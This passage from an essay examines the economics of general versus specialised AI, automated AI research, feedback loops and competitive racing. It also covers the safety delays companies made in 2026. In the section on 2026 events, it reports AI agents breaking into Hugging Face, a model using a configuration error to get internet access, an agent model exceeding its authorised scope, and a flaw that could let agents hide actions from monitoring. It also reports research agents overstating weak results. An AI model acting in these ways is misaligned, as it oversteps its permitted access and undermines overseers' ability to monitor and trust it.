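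Their argument about resources matters more. A system with a fixed amount of computation can put all of it into one task or divide it among many. Training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but it can make a model worse if they conflict. They therefore expect an AI trained to fold both proteins and laundry to be worse at each than a specialist. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single method is best for every possible problem.

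The theorem has little bearing on commercial AI because it covers all possible problems, and nearly all of these are meaningless, like finding a pattern in random noise. The tasks people pay for have much in common, because most of them involve language, arithmetic and knowledge of the same world. Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialised systems using the example of proteins and laundry, which have almost nothing in common. The argument would be much harder to make for contracts and business letters.

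They also accept that a model can specialise internally. In a mixture of experts, a large model contains many smaller networks and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Drexler had already described a translation system in which such networks specialised without anyone specifying how, and the design increased the model's capacity about a thousandfold. A customer who buys such a model still buys one general product. If internal specialisation counts as specialising, the advice to specialise is compatible with building a single system for everything.

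Faster learning would still make specialised models cheaper to build. The one in the earlier example cost $5 million and needed 556 million requests to pay for itself. If a system that learns quickly could produce one for $10,000, the model would pay for itself after about 1.1 million requests, and many more companies could afford their own. But a system that could learn any job in an afternoon would itself be general in the sense that matters to an employer. Companies would then have many specialised models, produced by one very general system.

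### Mathematics, proteins and algorithms

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school students, allows an unusually clear comparison between specialised and general systems. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took three days. In 2025, a version of Google's general Gemini model read the problems in ordinary English and scored 35 points within the contest's time limit. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general reasoning model.

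Within a year, general models had overtaken specialised ones at a task that seemed well suited to specialists. The comparison is imperfect because the problems change every year and Google had given its model extra training in mathematics. The company Harmonic also reported solving five of the six problems in 2025 with a specialised prover. Its system writes proofs in Lean, which may suit customers who need a guarantee that a proof is correct.

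AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Goldfeder and colleagues treat it as the model example of a specialised system, because its developers chose both the training and the design for this one task. Its training data also help explain its success. Biologists had spent decades measuring protein structures and putting them in a public database, and ordinary text contains very little of that information.

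A general model can use a specialised one as a tool instead of replacing it. For example, it can suggest which protein a biologist might study, run AlphaFold and explain the result. This resembles Drexler's picture of a coordinator with many services. But if customers deal only with the general model, its developer may collect most of the money.

AlphaEvolve combines general and specialised systems by putting general language models inside a specialised search. Each new problem requires a new evaluator, but Google doesn't have to train a new model. This makes both broad knowledge and narrow testing cheaper, because each customer pays only for the part specific to its problem.

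In all three fields, general models do more of the work when the task depends on language and reasoning, while specialised parts remain in use where they supply unusual data or a reliable check. This favours building general models and surrounding them with specialised tools over building a single system that does everything alone.

### The argument from uneven ability

AI Impacts and Grace expect that if developers build general systems, those systems will be much better than people at many skills by the time they first match people at everything, because skills improve unevenly. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, similarly concluded in 2016 that whatever set of occupations a forecaster picks as the test of human level, AI will probably be vastly superhuman at many others by the time it passes.

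Suppose an AI system has four skills, and 1 stands for the human level. The table compares three ways in which it might improve.

| | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C | Skill D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All four skills double | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Only D improves | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D stalls and the others double three times | 32 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 |

If all four skills double together, the system will be at 8, 4 and 2 times human level in the other three when D reaches 1. The 8 is the ratio of its best skill to its worst today, 4 divided by 0.5. The more uneven a system is today, the further ahead of people it will be in its best skill by the time it matches them at everything.

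The O-ring model's incentives might make the lead smaller, since a developer earns more by fixing the weakest skill than by improving the best one. In the extreme case, only D improves. Even then, the system is still well ahead of people in A and B when it becomes general, because improving one skill doesn't normally require giving up another. So the conclusion holds even if the skills don't all double together, as long as the weakest one eventually catches up and the system keeps its existing leads.

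The value of the lead depends on whether the numbers measure speed or quality. If they measure speed, and a person spends an hour on each of four parts of a job, today's system already finishes the job in 3 hours and 45 minutes, slightly sooner than the person. After all four skills double, it needs less than two hours. If the numbers measure quality, and one bad part ruins the whole job, today's system is useless on its own, and after the doubling it only matches a person. An eightfold lead in quality is also impossible for some skills, such as writing down a phone number.

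The argument fails if D never reaches 1. The system could then become 32 times as good as people at one skill without becoming general. Companies would sell it for A, B and C, and keep paying people to do D. This would resemble Drexler's world of excellent services, except that no service would match people at D.

A long stall is more likely for some skills than for others. Epoch AI expects AI to take longer to master skills that evolution has had a long time to perfect in people, and skills for which developers don't have far more training data than a person sees in a lifetime. Perception and movement are old in evolutionary terms, so physical skills may lag. Language is much newer, and there is an enormous amount of text to train on. Among the cognitive skills, those with few examples and slow results, such as choosing a company's strategy, are probably the most likely to stall.

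However, weak skills have often improved quickly. In 2021, language models couldn't reliably do arithmetic, and they now solve research-level mathematics problems. If a weak skill is holding back sales, a developer can collect data for it, give the model a tool or pay experts to write examples. These methods don't always work, but a skill that has been weak for two years may still improve.

It can also be hard to know which skill is the weakest. In people, being good at one thing usually predicts being good at similar things, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how this pattern may not hold in AI. In one test, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were rather small, and every model they tried did substantially worse. Newer models may not make this mistake, but a single score for "arithmetic"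 would have hidden it. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison (2025), used "Jagged AGI" to describe models that were superhuman in some areas but still needed human experts to work out where they could be trusted.

These hidden weaknesses give buyers a reason to pay for a specialised product with a known record, even if a general model has a higher average score. They are less important when one success is enough. Coey's *On Jaggedness* gives the example of an AI system working on a single valuable project, where its best performance may matter more than its worst. The paper also cautions that a test based on a system's worst skill gives a late warning, because by the time a very uneven system matches people at that skill, it will be far beyond them on average.

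The unevenness may also last. *The shape of AGI* argues that AI systems will stay hard to compare with people even after AGI arrives, possibly for longer than AGI takes to build. A company deciding whom to hire would then still have to find out, as it does today, which parts of the job the AI would do far better than any applicant and which it would do about as well.

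## Why do AI companies want systems that outperform their own researchers?

AI research may be the most valuable integrative task an AI company could automate. Skilled researchers are scarce and expensive, and an improvement they find can benefit every later model. The company also gains from it without selling anything. The Information calls an automated AI researcher the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. Developers report that AI agents already do a large part of the work. In the most direct independent test so far, however, agents managed the engineering but failed at the research.

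### What a better researcher is worth

An AI developer has much more to gain from a system that outperforms its researchers than a restaurant chain has from a booking system that is more accurate than its staff, because the researchers' decisions determine how well the developer uses a huge computing budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model, and that 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

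Suppose a developer spends $3 billion a year on research, of which $1 billion is pay and $2 billion is computing. A system that matched its researchers and cost nothing to run would save the $1 billion in pay. But a system that chose experiments well enough to double the progress from every dollar would be worth as much as a second $3 billion research programme. The developer therefore has a strong reason to want a system that is better than its researchers, not just cheaper.

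The gains also carry over from one model to the next. AlphaEvolve cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. At that rate, a company that spends $5 billion a year on training would save $50 million a year. Rivals may eventually find the same improvement or hire someone who knows it, but until then the developer keeps the whole saving.

An AI company can run another copy of a model as soon as it has the chips, which is a faster way to get more research done than hiring. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but a company can't keep that up for long in a field with few experts.

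OpenAI's spending is good evidence that the incentive is real. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for each of the heaviest users. Running the models costs OpenAI less than that, but it also gives up computing capacity that could serve customers.

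### What the companies say they have reached

Anthropic divides its employees' work into levels. A new employee fixes a broken button that someone else noticed, a more experienced one works out why a network is slow, and the most senior employees decide what to build next. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code by May 2026. On a test where Claude has to make a piece of training code run faster, the speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times over successive models.

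In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set targets of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 system could also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first target, but its published figures don't include a comparison with human interns.

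By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. A day of agent work here means eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent solves the problem. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text that agents produced, although important planning may take few words.

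The agents have taken over some work. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions.

Each company is measuring itself and has a commercial interest in impressive results. For example, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, but left this out of the 81-page technical report on the models. Staff surveys can also be inaccurate. Anthropic's researchers estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, but METR has found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR raises this problem in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier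 Anthropic report.

Anthropic has also said that it found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. Its gains in coding could still have been very large. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### An independent test

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could answer a research question without help. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

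The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started well, with ideas similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets. They presented the negative results as real findings, though the tests were too weak to support them. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

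The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

The standard was high, since the original authors had worked on their questions for months and plenty of competent researchers fail to get into NeurIPS. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The original authors also knew that an AI had written the papers they reviewed, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But they criticized basic faults, such as conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, so bias probably doesn't explain the low scores.

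Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly all the same faults when they repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, so the problem wasn't specific to one model. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some.

Other evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving, at least for single decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions by people and by Claude. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. A research project requires many such decisions in a row, and the researcher has to notice when an early one was wrong, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test were particularly bad at doing.

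### When does AI research speed itself up?

If AI makes research faster, the research produces better AI, which makes research faster again. This loop doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate, because ideas also get harder to find. In industries from farming to computer chips, keeping progress steady has taken more and more research.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains the condition for acceleration in terms of doublings. If doubling all the research done so far exactly doubles the quality of the software, progress continues at the same percentage rate. If quality more than doubles, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If quality less than doubles, progress slows.

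Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that researchers could, in principle, measure. They combine staff, AI agents and computing for experiments into a single quantity called research effort. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Progress in AI keeps accelerating, even without more people or chips, if

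r × s × u > 1.

Here, a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually improves the efficiency of AI software by r%. Software is more efficient when it takes less computation to train a model of a given ability. A 1% improvement in efficiency raises the index by s hundredths of a point, and u is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher. As ideas become harder to find, r gets smaller.

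Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put s at about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. If each full point increases research effort by 15%, a 0.065-point rise increases it by about 1%, which eventually improves efficiency by another 1%. At that rate the loop sustains itself but doesn't accelerate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to accelerate, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than 15%.

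### The number that decides the matter

The actual gain per point is the least certain of the three numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for it. Their rough estimate starts from the survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

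Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answers exaggerate the gain. They also point out that faster staff speed up only part of the research, since experiments also need computing. Economists often assume that an input matters in proportion to its share of the cost. On that assumption, if staff pay is a third of the cost of research, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6 times, or 3% a point instead of 9%.

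However, the threshold could be much lower than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of annual software efficiency gains ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The table shows the threshold for some of these estimates, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
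| 10-fold | 7% |

With a tenfold improvement, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough for acceleration, while 3% would still fall well short. The tenfold estimate is the highest, but it is hard to dismiss for that reason alone because it covers the whole training process, while the lowest estimates cover only the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues are probably right that AI progress isn't yet accelerating on its own, because the survey figure is so generous, but how far it is from doing so is uncertain. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models become more useful for research.

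Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues more confidently that progress will accelerate, for two reasons. It estimates that software has improved faster than research effort has grown, which would make r greater than 1. It also considers a future in which AI does all the research, so better software expands the whole research workforce instead of only making some researchers more productive. But it measures research effort by the number of human researchers. If much of the progress came from the growing supply of chips for experiments, that method overstates the researchers' contribution.

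A developer can profit from the loop even when the product r × s × u is well below the threshold. If the product is 0.5, a 10% improvement in efficiency eventually leads to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. The product is nearly 0.6 at 9% a point and about 0.2 at 3%, and even 0.2 would turn a 10% improvement into more than 12%. Companies therefore have a reason to automate research even if they expect no dramatic acceleration.

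### What full automation could do

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy. In the model, progress in one field of research can help others. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

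In one simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of research in other fields, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Like the infinite incomes in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, this result is better read as a sign of very rapid growth than as a predicted date. Bottlenecks don't prevent such growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

The two economics papers agree that automating AI research leads to explosive progress only if feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers and Cunningham and colleagues build on the earlier model. The papers' conclusions sound different mainly because the six-year simulation starts with software research fully automated, while Cunningham and colleagues study the effects of today's partial automation.

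Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold also leaves out the feedback loop through revenue, in which better models bring in more money to buy chips for training even better models. They expect this loop to be slower than the one through research, but including it would lower the threshold.

An AI company could settle much of the disagreement by randomly assigning stronger and weaker models to its research teams and comparing how much progress each team made. It could also publish how much of its research budget it spends on running AI agents, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues couldn't find for any company.

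### Why an acceleration might stop early

A loop that is strong enough today may weaken later. Suppose half the cost of training goes on moving data between chips and half on calculations, and AI can improve only the calculations. Even if AI made the calculations free, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve dominates the cost. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

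Chips may be a more serious limit. Many of the best ideas in AI work well only in very large models, so a system that invented better training methods might have to wait for the computing power to use them. It would also need chips to test its ideas. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, likewise, an unlimited supply of one input adds little while another stays scarce.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI is on track to do most AI R&D within a few years, and that preliminary evidence suggests this could compress years of progress into months or less. The companies' figures support the first claim better than the second, since OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than the use of its agents and their coding output.

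An acceleration could also be limited to certain skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve AI software from the broad ones that most customers pay for. Because training code is easy to test, AI could improve much faster at writing it than at work that takes years to judge. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could produce extraordinary mathematics and software, while law firms and hospitals might see little more than lower prices for models similar to those they already use.

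Narrow progress might still benefit other kinds of work. A system trained only to improve models' test scores could discover a way for them to learn from far fewer examples, which would help most in work where examples are scarce.

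## What could keep companies from building systems that outperform people?

A company that could profit from superhuman AI may still delay building it or decide not to. Customers may not trust the system, regulators or courts may make the company pay for harm the system does, and the company's own staff may think it too dangerous. AI Impacts was referring to social and legal obstacles like these when it called the ninth step of its argument uncertain. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on new models because of safety concerns. Most of the delays lasted only weeks, partly because of competition.

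### Systems that customers can't trust

Grace points out that AI has a serious disadvantage as an employee, because nobody understands it well enough to be sure what it will do. This costs the employer money, because a system whose goals differ slightly from the employer's does slightly worse work, and even a system with exactly the right goals is worth less if the employer can't confirm that it has them.

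Suppose an AI agent would save a law firm $500 a case but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something that costs $1 million, such as sending a confidential file to the other side. The expected loss is $1,000 a case, so the firm should keep its staff. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is only $1. But a firm that can't tell which of these chances is right may turn down the agent in either case.

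Grace uses similar reasoning to question whether companies want the most single-minded agents. She imagines a thermostat that upgrades the house, pays for research and eventually builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. Few people would buy such a thermostat, and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. She therefore expects companies to settle for agents with enough initiative to be useful, but not so much that the side effects outweigh the benefits. Because other people will bear some of those side effects, she also expects companies to give agents more freedom than would be best for society.

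OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra fits her argument. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers would pay much less for an agent that might use their files and accounts in ways they hadn't authorised.

Customers get less value from a system's ability when they can't trust it, but they still want that ability. The law firm would gladly pay for a more capable agent it could rely on, so developers have a commercial reason to make their systems easier to check. Lack of trust becomes less of an obstacle as they get better at this.

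### Valuable technologies that people held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that economic pressure is weaker than people tend to assume. She lists technologies that look valuable but seem to have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone people or edit their genes, even in countries that have no agreement with each other about it. China imprisoned a man who edited the genes of babies.

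Progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn this into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

The strep A case may not show that caution can outweigh a strong commercial incentive, because a vaccine can save many lives and still earn its maker little if most of the patients are poor. Fracking is a better test, because companies stood to earn a great deal from it. France banned fracking in 2011, but that didn't stop American companies from developing the technology and using it to make the United States the world's largest producer of oil and gas.

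One reply is that AI is much easier to copy than a gas field. Grace quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that suitable chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their methods. He expects five other developers to be able to build a catastrophically dangerous system two years after the leading developer can. Anyone who stole a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would also have the model without developing it.

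Copying is less of an obstacle to restraint than this suggests, at least for now, because training a frontier model, or running a stolen one for millions of customers, takes data centres that are expensive and hard to hide. Governments could therefore slow AI by restricting the supply of chips, one of the options Grace lists. But chips and training methods improve every year, so a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach and harder to control.

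Another reply, which is harder to answer, is that AI is worth more than any of the technologies on her list. None of them offered companies a share of the world's wages, and a larger potential gain makes it worth spending more on lobbying, moving to a friendlier country or breaking the rules.

### When does holding back pay?

A company's best choice can depend on what its rivals do. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two companies each decide whether to build a powerful system, at a cost of 1. If there is no disaster, a company that builds alone takes 10 from its rival, and if both build, neither takes anything. In a disaster, each company loses 10. Grace sets the chance of disaster at 50% if either company builds. The table shows one company's average payoff at 50% and, under the same rules, at 10%.

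| | 10% risk, rival holds back | 10% risk, rival builds | 50% risk, rival holds back | 50% risk, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Company builds | 7 | −2 | −1 | −6 |

When the risk is 10%, a company does better by building whatever its rival does, just as a developer did better by investing in the contest between developers. Both companies therefore build and end up with −2, although both would prefer 0.

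When the risk is 50%, the company does best by copying its rival. If both hold back, neither gains by building, so restraint is stable. But if each expects the other to build, they both build and get −6.

If the chance of disaster is p, building alone yields 9 − 20p on average, so restraint is stable once p passes 45%. Above 90%, a company should hold back even if its rival builds. Grace stresses that her numbers are made up, and the thresholds depend heavily on them. If each company lost 100 in a disaster instead of 10, restraint would be stable at any risk above about 8%. According to Grace, the typical AI researcher in surveys at the time put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5% to 10%.

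Companies may also fail to hold back because they disagree about the risk. Suppose one company in the original game puts the chance of disaster at 10% and the other at 60%. The optimistic company builds. The pessimistic one then expects −7 if it builds and −10 if it holds back, so it builds too.

### A race in which safety costs time

Companies can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

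A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system succeeds, 1 − e if another team's system succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e measures the enmity between teams, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to finish first, but it also makes a disaster more likely if it wins. If no team knows how able anyone is, including itself, these effects balance when

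s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, so that the largest possible lead in ability is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

| What teams know about ability | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
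| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does knowing more about the teams' abilities. A team that knows it is weak has good reason to take risks. If all the teams know one another's ability, the strongest team's lead limits how careful it can be. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the level of enmity, e, so a lead of 0.3 and an e of 1 give a 70% chance of disaster. By this reasoning, the shrinking gaps between AI models on LM Arena are bad for safety, even though they are good for customers.

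In the model, every team has to race and one always finishes, so it can't be used to predict whether companies will build superhuman AI. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, but a developer of AI agents may need them to win customers.

One team's safety work can also make a rival's system safer. Grace built a rough model in which half of the benefit of a team's safety work goes to its opponent. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent puts no effort into safety, and a team that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of finishing first. The team should still put all its effort into safety, because making the opponent's system safer is worth more than winning. But what is at stake in her model is the future of humanity, and a company that cares only about profit would gain nothing by making its competitor's product safer.

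### What companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the whole field, rather than asking any company to slow down, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is much the same problem as in Grace's game with a 10% risk, where each company builds although both would prefer not to.

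In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. This became a test of Grace's 2022 guess that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for "a decent slow-down".

So far, the slowdown has been modest. OpenAI has paused some training, mainly in response to its own accidents. According to Axios, it paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the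 flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

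Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Anthropic announced a delay without having had an accident. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says the company wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

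The company is also moving staff from making models more capable to making them safer. Dozens of engineers have already moved, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue during the delay, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models in November. Its share price rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

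There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences. An earlier delay may have been a larger sacrifice. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead by doing so.

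Competition discouraged restraint throughout the year. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, a change that Semafor said was meant to avoid slowing development. The new policy resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead.

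The US government also refused to slow AI down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that President Trump pushed back against the companies' calls and that the White House doesn't want to lose its edge over China. They add that a company could in theory slow down at any time, but that the leaders' proposals depend on cooperation between companies and, to some extent, on regulation. OpenAI did act on its own when it postponed selling shares to the public while it worked on safety.

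Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Both effects are plausible, and a company can adopt a rival's safety practice without slowing down.

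### Promises and penalties

A voluntary promise barely reduces what a company gains by breaking it, apart from the damage to its reputation. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its terms as voluntary commitments. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

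Promises like these can work in Grace's game when the risk is 50%, because each company wants to hold back as long as its rival does. An auditor's confirmation that the rival is keeping its promise may be enough to persuade a company to keep its own. When the risk is 10%, the same confirmation wouldn't help, because a company that knows its rival is holding back can earn 7 by breaking its promise.

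A penalty lowers the payoff from building. In the game with a 10% risk, if building carried an expected fine of more than 7, neither company would gain by being the only one to build. If the expected fine were more than 8, holding back would be the better choice even if the rival built. If regulators caught only half of the offenders, the actual fine would have to be twice the expected fine.

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. For Anthropic, the maximum in 2026 would be about $138 million, based on its 2025 revenue. The maximum in 2027 would be roughly $1 billion if Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 matches the first half. A company might still accept a fine of that size to stay ahead of its rivals.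 But the Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost it far more.

Liability works similarly, by making a company pay for the harm its systems cause, but a company can't pay more than it has. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition between developers would lead to catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments carried on as usual. Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments could just about cover a $100 billion disaster, but a $1 trillion disaster would probably bankrupt the company and leave the victims to bear much of the loss.

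The experts also judged that AI users and the public are most exposed to the risks, while developers and governments are most responsible for reducing them. This mismatch is a good reason to require audits before an accident instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. According to UA.News, Amodei now also wants US law to require independent testing and to let a regulator block the release of a model that is too dangerous. Such a law would also protect Anthropic from losing customers to less careful rivals, at least American ones.

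### A lower level of ability or a later date?

Almost all the restraint that companies showed in 2026 consisted of delays. OpenAI restarted its training after fixing the flaws, and Anthropic plans to start in January if it is satisfied with its security. AI models took fourteen months to go from failing nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving nearly all of it. A six-week delay is about a tenth of that time and, on its own, has little effect on what AI can eventually do.

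A delay that applies to every new model would matter more. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days. A wait that long would allow at most about four to six generations of AI-built models a year, however fast AI became at research. It could limit the feedback loop that makes automated research attractive. Models would still improve, and developers in other countries wouldn't have to wait.

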